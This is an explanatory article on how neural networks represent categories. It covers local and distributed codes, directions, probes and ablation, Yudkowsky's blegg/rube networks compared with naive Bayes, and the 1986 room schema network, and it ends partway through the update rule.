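# How neural networks represent categories: distributed patterns and dedicated concept nodes

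## What it means for a network to represent a category

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple, connected elements called units or neurons. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, and passes it along its connections to other units. Engineers use such networks to recognise objects in photographs, to translate and, in the large language models behind chatbots, to write. Nearly all of this work involves categories. For example, a network that labels photographs has to treat thousands of very different cat pictures as pictures of one kind of thing. The category "cat" might be represented by one unit or by a combination of many units, or it might have no location inside the network and show only in what the network does. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued over these options since at least the 1970s, and researchers who study the internal workings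 of language models now face the same question.

### Units, weights and settling

A simple example network has three units, which stand for "has feathers", "has a beak" and "lays eggs". An activation of +1 means yes, −1 means no and 0 means unknown. Every connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. A positive weight pushes two units towards the same value, and a negative weight pushes them towards opposite values. In this network, a two-way connection of weight +1 links each pair of units. To update a unit, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. The unit goes to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its current value.

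Suppose somebody sees only feathers. The feathers unit is clamped, meaning that it stays fixed at its observed value, +1, while the other units change. The beak unit receives 1 + 0 = 1 and goes to +1. The egg unit then receives 1 + 1 = 2 and also goes to +1. Another round of updates changes nothing, so the network has settled, having filled in two features from the one observed. It would also wrongly fill in feathers for a platypus if the beak and egg units were clamped at +1 for its bill and eggs.

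The network has two attractors, one with all three units at +1 and the other with all three at −1. An attractor is a stable pattern to which the network returns from nearby ones. If the network starts with feathers and a beak but no eggs, and no unit is clamped, the egg unit flips to +1 whatever the order of the updates. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the physicist John Hopfield, who studied networks of this type in 1982, compared settling to a ball rolling through a landscape until it stops in the nearest valley. The height of the landscape is called energy. In the bird network, it is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of the weight times the two activations. Flipping the egg unit to +1 completes the bird pattern and lowers the energy from +1 to −3.

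A network can learn its weights instead of having a designer set them. Donald Hebb, a neuroscientist, proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together, and many learning rules for artificial networks build on his idea. With such a rule, a network given enough examples of feathered things with beaks develops a positive weight between its feather and beak units.

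Every unit in the bird network connects to every other, which is what "fully connected" means in the literature on such networks. Today the phrase usually describes a network whose units are arranged in layers, as they are in most current networks, with activity running from the input layer through to the output. In *Fully Connected Neural Network*, Ghojogh (2023) defines such a network as fully connected when all the units of one layer feed all the units of the next. Units within a layer are not connected to each other. The network computes each layer once, in order, without settling, and the last layer holds the answer. Below, "fully connected" has the older meaning.

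### Local and distributed representations

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. A local representation uses one unit for each thing represented. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Hinton and his colleagues also argue that distributed representations generalise better and often need fewer units, but the definitions don't depend on that argument.

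Whether a representation is local or distributed depends on what it is taken to represent. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with a model of reading in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to a defender of local codes. The model has one layer of units for letters in given positions and, above it, a layer with one unit for each word. The word *time* activates four letter units, each of which also responds to other words with the same letter in the same place. The letter layer is therefore local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving". Both descriptions are relative, and they mean little until someone specifies what they are relative to.

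Even when the things being represented are fixed, local and distributed schemes can be hard to tell apart, as Hinton and colleagues admit. A local unit often becomes partly active for similar items. In the reading model, for example, *blur* also excites the unit for *blue*. In many local schemes, activation spreads from a concept's unit to its neighbours, so many units end up active, as in a distributed scheme. The remaining difference, according to Hinton and colleagues, is that a local scheme has one particular unit that serves as a "handle" to which a name or any other arbitrary fact can easily attach.

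A network's knowledge of a category also lies in its weights. When a distributed pattern is not active, it does "not exist anywhere", in the words of the 1986 chapter. The network keeps only the weights that allow it to re-create the pattern, and each weight helps to store many patterns. Activity can be distributed even when the stored knowledge is local. In the reading model, the letters of *time* form a distributed pattern, but the knowledge that they make a word is stored entirely in the connections of a single word unit.

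### Three ways for a category to be present

The simplest way for a network to represent a category is with a concept node, a single unit dedicated to the category and connected to the features of its members. The word unit for *time* is an example.

At the other extreme, the category exists only in the network's behaviour. The bird network has no bird unit, yet it completes partial descriptions as if it had the concept, because one of its attractors is the pattern that birds share. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Neural Categories* describes a slightly larger network of this sort, which predicts an object's hidden properties although it has "no explicit node" for the object's kind.

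A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many units' activations, and it falls between a dedicated concept node and a distributed pattern. For example, a layer of two units, A and B, might respond to animals as follows.

| Animal | Unit A | Unit B | (A + B) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wren | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Mouse | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Neither unit represents birds on its own. Unit A is 0 for both a wren and a horse, and unit B has the same value for an ostrich and a mouse. But half the sum of their values is 1 for both birds and −1 for both mammals, and half the difference, A minus B, gives size. A unit in the next layer with a weight of ½ from each would detect birds without intermediate steps.

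A category can therefore be both distributed and explicit. The bird category in the table is distributed because both units encode it and both also encode size. It is explicit because a single weighted sum of the units recovers it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, calls such a code trivially distributed because it is a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. Rotating the table's axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for birds and one for size. A dedicated unit is the special case of a direction in which one unit has all the weight.

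Whether categories line up with single units depends partly on the design of the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, explain that some layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the individual units meaningful axes. In the main channel that carries information between the layers of a language model, no operation singles out individual units, and a category may point anywhere. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions in general is the linear representation hypothesis. The survey treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with well-documented exceptions. (A layer can also hold more directions than it has units if they overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.)

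A layer can contain information without having a direction that represents it. Hinton and colleagues describe units that encode the position of a dot, with one group for its horizontal coordinate and another for its vertical coordinate. A further unit that receives input from these groups cannot respond to the positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁), whatever its weights. For both wanted positions to exceed the unit's threshold, the four weights must sum to more than twice the threshold. For both unwanted positions to stay at or below it, the same weights must sum to at most twice the threshold. The layer fully determines the answer, but extracting it takes an additional step, such as a layer with one unit for each combination of coordinates. The useful distinction is therefore between information that is explicit and information that needs further computation, which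 is separate from how many units represent it.

### Three tests and what they miss

Researchers usually begin with selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to all others. A common index comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018):

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other categories. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 0.9 on photographs of beds and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. One weakness, noted in the paper, is that a unit with a little information about every category scores low. The index can also completely miss a direction that runs across a thousand units, because it is computed for one unit at a time.

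High scores also need careful interpretation. Plaut and McClelland discuss a study of 850 neurons in the temporal lobe, in which one neuron responded strongly to a single face out of 27 and weakly to another. The neuron may have been a detector for that face, or it could equally have responded to a feature that the face shares with many people outside the sample. Showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on all possible things, so a study can only estimate how rarely the neuron responds.

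A probe is a classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train on the activations of many units in a layer to predict a property of the input. A linear probe learns one weight for each unit and adds up the weighted activations, so training it amounts to searching for a direction. Trained on the table above, it would find the bird category at once. Success shows that the information can be read from the activations, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warned that it is less clear what else success shows. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use what the probe reads, and the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property, as the frequency of a word correlates with its part of speech. Failure does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple, but a more powerful probe may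 compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

Olah gives an example of a probe that succeeds for a doubtful reason. In it, a network has one unit for each pairing of shape and colour, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly because it can put a weight on every red pairing. Olah does not think that this code has a "red" feature, although a direction for red does exist by the definition above. The dispute is over whether a readable direction is enough or the network must also treat red as one thing, and a probe cannot settle it.

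One safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on random labels and count only the margin by which the real probe beats it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six language models were tested on a task about the colours of objects, and the right answer was among their ten best guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time. The control probes scored between 88 and 98.5 per cent and beat the real ones on every model, so the study recorded all six results as null. Because the labels included only about eight colours, a probe could do well just by learning which words occur as answers.

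An intervention removes or changes a unit or direction and measures the effect on the network's output. Deleting a unit (ablation) means holding its activation at zero. To delete a direction w from a layer's activations h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the table, the bird direction is (1, 1). Removing each animal's component along this direction turns both the ostrich and the horse into (1, −1), and both the wren and the mouse into (−1, 1). This preserves the difference in size but removes the difference between birds and mammals. Deleting unit A is much less selective, since it makes the ostrich identical to the mouse but leaves the wren and the horse as far apart as before. Adding (2, 2) to the horse's activations gives exactly those of the ostrich. If the rest of the network then produces bird-like output, the direction has a causal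 effect.

This is the only one of the three tests that addresses whether the network uses the information, but it too can mislead. Barez and colleagues stress that the network may have used the information even if removing it changes nothing, because a redundant copy or another pathway can take over. If removing it does change something, the removal may have damaged neighbouring information. Pushing activations along a direction may also work through a route the network does not normally use.

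How important a unit appears also depends on whether accuracy is measured across all classes or for a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a unit selective for beds barely lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy, although highly selective units were crucial for recognising specific classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that one reason is that gains on other classes can offset the loss. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found little relation between a unit's selectivity and its effect on overall accuracy, and a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between selectivity and the effect on the worst-hit class.

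Deleting units also tests a network at only one moment, so deleting them from a finished network cannot show whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting class-selective units does more damage early in training than later.

### Four questions for every case

The networks in this literature range from a handful of units to billions of weights, and comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

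A category may be in a single unit, in a direction in activation space, or only in the network's behaviour. Activity and stored knowledge can differ, as they do in the reading model, so an account of where the category is has to cover the weights as well as the activations.

Representing a category requires units and connections. A fully connected network of N units has N(N − 1)/2 connections, which is 3 for the bird network and 435 for the 30 units that Hopfield used in 1982. He also tried 100 units, which would make 4,950 connections, but this was too much for his computer, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

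A network's speed can mean two things, and a design can be fast in one sense but slow in the other. The first is the time it takes to reach an answer, counted in rounds of updating or in layers. The second is the number of examples or training steps it needs to learn the category.

Networks differ in what happens when the part that stands for a category is removed or changed. If the word unit for *time* is deleted, *time* is no longer a word to the model, as Plaut and McClelland put it. The bird network has no single unit for the category that could be deleted. If the connection between feathers and eggs is cut and the feathers unit is clamped again, the egg unit still goes to +1 because the signal reaches it through the beak unit.

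## Two small networks that sort objects into two kinds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, set his example in an imaginary factory. Objects come down a conveyor belt, and a worker sorts them into two bins. Most objects are either "bleggs" or "rubes". A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical rube is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium. The worker checks some of an object's features and wants to predict the rest.

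*Neural Categories* describes two networks that sort objects into bleggs and rubes. Both have one unit for each of five features: colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior. An activation of +1 stands for the blegg value of a feature, −1 for the rube value and 0 for unknown. In Network 1, every feature unit has a two-way connection to each of the other four, as in the bird network. In Network 2, each feature unit connects only to a sixth unit in the centre, the concept node.

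### How each network reaches an answer

Network 1 learns its weights by Hebb's rule from the objects on the belt. The essay then introduces an awkward object, furred and egg-shaped but reddish purple, and gives its colour an activation of −2/3. Nobody has checked whether it glows or what it contains.

If every connection has a weight of 1, the luminance unit receives 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3 and goes to +1. The interior unit receives the same 4/3 plus 1 from luminance, and also goes to +1. Nothing changes after that, so the network has settled, and it predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium. As with birds in the bird network, bleggs are represented by an attractor and have no unit of their own.

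In Network 2, activation flows from the observed units to the centre and then to the unobserved units, luminance and interior. The centre receives an input of 4/3, goes to +1 and passes this value on to them. The prediction is the same as before.

Yudkowsky prefers Network 2 because it needs fewer connections, answers sooner and avoids counting the same evidence twice. Simple arithmetic is enough to check each claim.

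### Connections and speed

For N features, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 connections. Network 2 needs N connections and one more unit than Network 1. With five features, Network 1 needs 10 connections and Network 2 needs 5. With a thousand features, they need 499,500 and 1,000.

The saving shrinks as categories are added, though, because each new concept node needs its own connections to the features. With 1,000 features and 500 categories, there would be 500,000 connections, slightly more than Network 1 has. Network 1 can store more patterns in its existing connections, up to a limit.

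The essay assumes that neurons fire about 20 times a second, so two steps, one in and one out, would take a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky contrasts this with somebody who sees a tiger and has to wait five minutes for a network to settle. Five minutes at that rate is 6,000 rounds, far more than Network 1 needs with five features. In the example above, it needed one update for each unobserved unit.

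The essay also warns that networks of this kind can oscillate. Two units joined by a weight of +1 show how. If one starts at +1 and the other at −1, and both update at the same moment, each takes the other's old value and they swap for ever. If they take turns, they agree after a single update. Yudkowsky describes Network 1 as asynchronous, which means that its units do take turns, and Hebb's rule gives each connection the same weight in both directions. Under those conditions every change of value lowers the network's energy. Five two-valued units have only 32 possible patterns, so the changes must stop. The warning is correct for networks with feedback in general, but it doesn't apply to Network 1 as the essay describes it. (Theorems on how long larger networks take to settle are a separate matter.)

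### What each network predicts

To test the claim about evidence, suppose that bleggs and rubes are equally common and that each feature independently matches its object's kind with probability 0.9. Then one blegg in ten is red, one in ten is smooth, and so on. The worker sees a blue, furred egg and wants to know whether it will glow.

Each of the three observed features is nine times as likely on a blegg as on a rube, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. Together they give odds of 9³ = 729 to 1, so the probability that the object is a blegg is 729/730. The prediction for luminance follows from it:

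P(glows) = 0.9 × 729/730 + 0.1 × 1/730 = 0.899

Network 2 can do exactly this calculation. Each connection into the central unit has a weight of ln 9, or 2.197, so three observed features give a total of 6.592. The unit turns its total x into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 729/730, or about 0.9986.

Network 1 connects features only in pairs. Two features of the same object agree if both match its kind or neither does, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The log odds of agreement, ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.516, are a natural choice for the weight between the two features. The luminance unit adds three such weights to get 4.549, which corresponds to a probability of 0.990.

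The interior unit has the same three inputs, so it also reaches 0.990, which is an activation of 0.98 on the scale from −1 to +1. Luminance receives this activation as if it were a fourth observation and rises to about 0.998. Network 1's estimate of the chance that the object stays dark is therefore 0.2 per cent, while the true chance is about 10 per cent.

The same calculation works for other numbers of observed features. The last column shows the results when each unobserved unit repeatedly updates to its expected value until the values stop changing.

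| Blegg features observed | Network 2 (exact) | Network 1, observed features only | Network 1 after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The correct probability that an object glows can never exceed 0.9, because one in ten bleggs doesn't glow, even if it is typical in every other way. Network 1's estimate can go higher. Once the network settles, its estimate is as high when the worker has seen only the object's colour as when four features are known, because the units for unobserved features keep raising each other's activation.

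Network 1 still makes the right guess in every row, so the error is harmless if the worker only has to choose a bin. The error matters if somebody has to decide how much to risk on the guess, for example whether to promise a customer that every object in a crate will glow.

### Why Network 2 is exact here

The test favours Network 2 because the objects fit the assumption built into that network. Yudkowsky explains this assumption in another 2008 essay, *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*. His example uses five properties of people: speaking a language, having ten fingers, wearing clothes, being vulnerable to hemlock and having red blood. Each is evidence for the others, so something that speaks Chinese probably wears clothes. But once we know that it is human, the properties may give no further evidence about each other. For example, a person who has lost a finger is no less likely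 than anyone else to wear clothes. The category then "screens off" each property from the rest, which means that the properties are conditionally independent given the category.

A classifier that makes this assumption is called naive Bayes, "naive" because the assumption is rarely quite true. Network 2 is mathematically equivalent to naive Bayes when its central unit is logistic and its weights equal the logarithms of the likelihood ratios.

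Fleck's university lecture notes, *Naive Bayes 1*, explain that modelling every interaction among n variables takes on the order of 2ⁿ numbers, and that the naive Bayes assumption reduces this to a multiple of n. A complete table for the five features and the kind would need 63 independent probabilities. Naive Bayes needs 11, one for how common bleggs are and two for each feature. It also handles missing observations easily. According to the textbook chapter *10.1 Probabilistic Learning*, it conditions on whichever features are known, and it makes no independence assumption when only one is known.

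The shape of the network also matters. Network 2 is a tree, which means there is only one route between any two units. On a tree, units can compute exact probabilities by passing messages, a method called belief propagation. Each unit sends each neighbour a summary of what it has received from its other neighbours, so no unit gets its own evidence back. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, notes that rules of this sort, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed, are guaranteed to reach the optimal beliefs if a network has no loops. For the blue, furred egg, the calculation takes three messages into the centre and two out.

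Network 2's central unit gives correct probabilities only because the wave of activation goes in once and out once. If the network ran by ordinary settling, the luminance and interior units would send their activations back to the centre, where its own predictions would count as new observations. From a single blue feature, it would then compute a probability of 0.90 that the object glows, when the correct figure is 0.82.

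### How loops count evidence twice

Network 1 has many loops. Colour affects luminance both directly and through shape, texture and interior. Yudkowsky describes the result as a circular suspicion. The belief that an object glows strengthens the belief that it contains vanadium, which strengthens the belief that it glows.

The figures in the table contain two errors that are easy to confuse. One comes from the weights. The value 1.516 measures the whole association between two features, including the indirect association through all the others. Colour, shape and texture are each evidence about luminance only because they are evidence about the same hidden kind, so adding up their three weights at the luminance unit counts that shared information three times. This error does not depend on how the network runs, and even an exact calculation with these weights would give 0.998 for the blue,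 furred egg.

Fitting all the weights jointly, so that the network as a whole reproduces the 82 per cent agreement between pairs, would avoid most of this error. The weight then falls from 1.516 to about 0.635, and with three features observed, Network 1 settles at 0.92, much closer to the correct 0.899. The remaining error comes mostly from the network's design, because adding pairwise evidence linearly cannot reproduce a probability that levels off at 0.9.

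The other error comes from the circulation itself. With the jointly fitted weights and only the colour observed, an exact calculation gives the correct value, 0.82, while settling gives 0.89. Both use the same weights, so the whole difference comes from the unobserved units passing evidence from the colour back and forth, which counts it more than once.

Loops don't always cause errors this large. Weiss and Freeman (1999), in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*, point to turbo codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data. Their decoder is equivalent to belief propagation on a graph with loops, and it performs close to the theoretical limit. In *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops*, Weiss proves that for one class of such graphs, belief propagation finds the most probable overall answer even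 though it gets the individual probabilities wrong, and shows how units can use the messages they receive to correct those probabilities. Network 1 similarly makes good guesses but gives bad probabilities. The proof doesn't cover it, however, because its five fully connected units contain ten triangles as well as longer loops.

Network 2 can double-count too, if its assumption is false. Suppose that one step in making these objects sets both colour and shape, so that within each kind either both match or both fail to match. Seeing that an object is blue and egg-shaped is then no more informative than seeing that it is blue. The correct odds for the blue, furred egg are 81 to 1, but Network 2 still computes 729 to 1. Its prediction for luminance is only slightly off, at 0.899 instead of 0.890, because everything passes through a central unit whose influence is limited.

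### Exceptions to the rule

The direct connections in Network 1 are useful for cases like one Yudkowsky imagines, in which red objects never glow but red objects with fur usually have all the other characteristics of bleggs. Network 1 can represent this with a strong link between colour and luminance, and strong links from texture to the features other than luminance.

For instance, let the weight between colour and luminance be 5, the weights from texture to shape and to interior be 3, and all others 1. The worker sees a red, furred object, so colour is clamped at −1 and texture at +1. The updates run as follows:

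- Luminance receives −5 + 1 = −4 and goes to −1.
- Shape receives −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 and goes to +1.
- Interior receives −1 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 2 and goes to +1.

Luminance now receives −5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −2 and doesn't change, so the network correctly predicts a dark egg containing vanadium. But the same strong link would make every blue object glow, even a smooth blue cube full of palladium, unless the luminance unit has a threshold that offsets the link.

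Network 2 has no good way to store the exception. A red, furred egg that contains vanadium has three blegg features and one rube feature, so the odds are 81 to 1 that it is a blegg, and the network gives it a probability of 0.89 of glowing. The network gives exactly the same probability to a blue, furred cube with vanadium, because the luminance unit receives only the activation of the centre, which is the same whichever feature is the rube one. Making colour count for more would not help much, since red would then also lower the predictions for shape and interior.

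Yudkowsky concedes that the extra connections help, "but not very much", because people rarely meet an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. That is a reasonable assumption about animals, but the choice between the networks is less stark than he suggests. A single exception needs only one direct link, and adding one between colour and luminance to Network 2 gives it six connections, compared with ten in Network 1. The link also creates a loop through the central unit, but this does no harm whenever the colour is known, because the colour unit is then clamped to its observed value and passes that value on whatever its neighbours do.

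Some facts are out of reach for both designs. In the essay's example, a sea-blue colour is strong evidence for vanadium and so is a spheroid shape, but the two together always mean palladium. Let the interior unit predict vanadium when its total input is above a threshold θ. Sea-blue contributes w₁ and spheroid contributes w₂, and an object with neither contributes nothing and should count as palladium. The requirements are:

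w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first two requirements imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. That contradicts the last requirement. Hinton and colleagues' dot-position example fails for the same reason. In Network 2 the contradiction arises at the centre, where the two contributions also add together.

The problem can be solved by adding a unit that becomes active only when both features are present and sends −2 to the interior unit. This new unit is in effect a concept node for sea-blue spheroids. If w₁ and w₂ are 1 and θ is 0.5, each feature alone gives the interior unit an input of 1, which is above the threshold, and the pair gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it.

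Yudkowsky suspects that people handle exceptions in much the same way. If somebody showed you twenty sea-blue objects and none of them glowed when the light was switched off, you would notice, perhaps because your brain had formed a new subcategory. If those twenty were scattered among a hundred other bleggs and rubes, you probably wouldn't. This is part of his case that the brain is closer to Network 2. He offers this as a guess, without an experiment, and says that neither network is biologically realistic.

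### Removing or changing the category

Network 2 represents the category in a single central unit, so the category is easy to remove. Without that unit, no path connects any two features, and the prediction for every unobserved feature falls back to 0.5, whatever the worker has seen. Holding the central unit at "rube" also affects every one of these predictions. The network would then give a blue, furred egg a 10 per cent chance of glowing and a 10 per cent chance of containing vanadium.

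Network 1, like the bird network, has no such target. Cutting the direct link between colour and luminance lowers the settled prediction for the same egg only from 0.998 to 0.989, because the other routes between them remain. Somebody would have to change most of the ten weights to remove the category.

The two networks also differ in what they need in order to learn. Network 1 only has to learn about pairs of visible features, so it can learn its weights from the objects on the conveyor belt. The central unit of Network 2 doesn't represent a visible feature, so either a teacher must label each object as a blegg or a rube, or the network must discover the two groups itself. The essay gives a learning rule only for Network 1.

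### The question that seems left over

A day after *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky published *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, which uses Network 2 to explain a familiar kind of pointless argument. Two people keep arguing about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, even though they agree that the air vibrates and that nobody has an experience of hearing.

His factory has a similar case. About 2 per cent of blue, egg-shaped objects contain palladium, and these are just as likely to glow in the dark as the others. Whether such an object counts as a blegg depends on why someone is asking. It belongs with the rubes if they have to choose a bin, but with the bleggs if they want to know whether it will glow. In both cases, the question about the category stands in for another question that has an answer.

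Suppose the worker has checked every property and found that the object is blue, egg-shaped and furred, that it glows, and that it contains palladium. In Network 1, every unit is now clamped and there is nothing left to compute, but in Network 2 no observation has fixed the central unit. Yudkowsky proposes that people have something like this unit in their heads, and that its unsettled state feels from the inside like a real question about whether the object is a blegg.

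He reads the dispute about Pluto in the same way. Astronomers knew its orbit, shape and mass, and people still argued over whether it was a planet. A mind built like Network 1 would feel that no question was left. He argues that even the reply that it depends on the definition of "planet" belongs to Network 2, because it treats the argument as one about how to wire the central unit.

In the naive Bayes version of Network 2, the five features and the weights completely determine the central unit's activation. The unit "can still vary", as he puts it, only if the weights do. For the glowing blue egg with palladium, the activation is 729/730. For an object with three blegg features and two rube features it is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 because there is nothing more to observe. The remaining doubt has no consequences for any of the five features. Two people with different weights could disagree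 about the centre while agreeing about everything they can see, much as in the argument about Pluto.

The proposal is a hypothesis about psychology. The essay shows that a network with a central unit would have a state left over once all the facts were known, but it offers no evidence that this state produces the feeling. One commenter on *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* reports having always found the debate about Pluto close to nonsensical. Another objects that every unit in Network 1 is left unsettled in the same way, since somebody also has to decide whether a thing counts as blue. The purple egg gives this objection some support. Its colour was −2/3 only because the designer of the example chose that number, and people can argue about where blue ends just as they argue about planets.

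A further comment defends the central unit on practical grounds. It corresponds to a label, and labels let people reason about much more complicated things, so an occasional confused argument is a fair price. (Another commenter goes too far in the same direction and supposes that a mind made of Network 1s could not categorise or predict at all. Network 1 made the right guess in every row of the table.)

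### Does the node stand for something real?

The argument about the leftover question assumes that a blegg is nothing more than its observable features. A commenter on *Neural Categories* doubts this, because five features don't usually go together by accident. Probably one physical process, perhaps geological, produces bleggs and another produces rubes. If so, the central unit tracks a common cause, and "is it really a blegg?" means "which process made this?"

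That question has a real answer. In the numerical example, 729/730 would be the probability that the blegg process made the blue, furred egg, and visiting the place where the objects come from could show whether it did. The worker had checked every feature on the list, but the list was incomplete.

A reply under the later essay accepts part of this. Many things do have something like a causal essence. Cat DNA, for example, doesn't mix with dog DNA, and it produces cats' surface characteristics. Causes like this are one reason naive Bayes works well in practice. But the method often finds useful clusters even where the true causes are nothing like a single central influence. So Network 2's success at predicting features doesn't prove that its central unit corresponds to anything outside the network. Knowing a common cause also doesn't settle every question about categories. For example, knowing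 exactly how Pluto formed would not tell anyone whether to call it a planet.

Other commenters dispute the guess about the brain. One of them, writing with hindsight, thinks the cortex is more like a sparsely connected version of Network 1, in which the word "blegg" is just another part that can activate other parts and be activated by them. On this view, the preference for a central unit reflects an intuition common in 2008, that networks work well only if their neurons form tidy logical hierarchies. Sparse wiring would also weaken the objection that Network 1 needs too many connections. If each of a thousand features connected to only ten others, the network would need 5,000 connections, compared with 499,500 if every feature connected to every other.

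The same commenter doubts that damage to any one place would destroy only the links among the features of, say, a tiger. A reply mentions agnosia, in which people fail to recognise what they see, and semantic dementia, in which they lose their knowledge of what things are. Both result mainly from damage to the temporal lobe. But semantic dementia usually erodes knowledge of many categories together, so it is weak evidence that each category has its own node.

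The exchange ends in near agreement that both kinds of link exist. Someone who sees a sliver of the label on a drinks can and has to guess what is printed on the far side probably recognises the can as Coke or Pepsi first, then works out the rest from that, which is inference through a central unit. People also notice that a battered, hot-pink Mercedes looks odd, because they have a sense of which colours, dents and makes of car go together without any category that connects them. Researchers who traced a diagnosis inside a language model have since found both kinds of link in a single network.

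## The 1986 room network: room types with no unit of their own

Psychologists applied the design of Network 1 to a larger problem two decades before Yudkowsky's essay. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) describes a fully connected network of 40 units that fills in the contents of a room from one or two items. It has units for ovens, beds and bathtubs but none for kitchens, bedrooms or bathrooms.

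Rumelhart and colleagues built the network to answer a question about schemata. A schema is a stored outline of a kind of thing, with default values for anything not observed. For example, someone who hears that a scene takes place in a kitchen assumes there is a sink. In the 1970s, AI researchers wrote such outlines into programs as data structures called frames or scripts. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, recall an objection from the time that understanding an everyday event usually takes several scripts at once. Rumelhart also thought that filling in one part of a schema should change the defaults for the other parts. According to him and his colleagues, no program had done this.

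### From descriptions of rooms to weights

The researchers asked two people to imagine an office and say which of 40 descriptors, such as "desk", "carpet" and "very small", applied to it. They then asked about a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and repeated the sequence with new rooms until they had 16 descriptions of each type, or 80 in all. According to a footnote, this was a quick way to get example data, not a formal experiment, and the researchers slightly modified the data to emphasise certain points. The results therefore show what such a network can do but are weak evidence about how people think of rooms.

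Each descriptor has one unit, with an activation between 0 and 1. The weight between units i and j comes from how often their descriptors occur together:

w_ij = −ln [ P(x_i = 0, x_j = 1) × P(x_i = 1, x_j = 0) / ( P(x_i = 1, x_j = 1) × P(x_i = 0, x_j = 0) ) ]

Here x_i = 1 means that descriptor i applies, and each P is the proportion of descriptions with that combination. Every unit also has a bias, a constant input equal to −ln [P(x_i = 0) / P(x_i = 1)]. The bias is negative for descriptors that apply in fewer than half of the descriptions.

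If 14 of the 80 descriptions include both an oven and a stove, one includes only an oven, one only a stove and 64 neither, the weight between the two units is ln(14 × 64), or about 6.8. Ovens and bathtubs presumably never occur together, which would make their weight infinitely negative, so the researchers assumed that every event has a probability of at least 0.00001. If 16 descriptions include an oven and 16 others a bathtub, the weight is then about −8.8. Descriptors that occur independently of each other get a weight of zero.

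The formula treats each pair separately, so it has the same fault that made Network 1 overconfident about bleggs. "Oven", "stove" and "refrigerator" each add their full weight to the input of "toaster", even though they are largely the same evidence that the room is a kitchen.

### Goodness, the quantity that settling increases

Rumelhart and his colleagues describe settling as a climb. Every pattern of activation has a goodness, which measures how well it fits the weights, the biases and any evidence from outside. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a handbook chapter with exercises on these models, gives the formula:

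G = Σ w_ij a_i a_j + Σ input_i a_i + Σ bias_i a_i

The first sum counts each pair of units once. Two active units with a positive weight between them raise the goodness, and two with a negative weight lower it. Goodness is essentially Hopfield's energy with the sign reversed, so minima of energy become maxima of goodness.

No unit has to compute G. A unit only adds up its net input, which is the weighted activation of its neighbours plus its bias and any outside input. If its activation changes by Δa while the others stay fixed, G changes by exactly net × Δa. The update rule makes sure that this product is never negative:

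- If the net input is positive, Δa = net × (1 − a).
- Otherwise, Δa = net × a.

A unit at 0.2 with a net input of 0.5 moves up by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to 0.6, and goodness rises by 0.2. If the units update one at a time, goodness never falls, and the network eventually stops at a peak.

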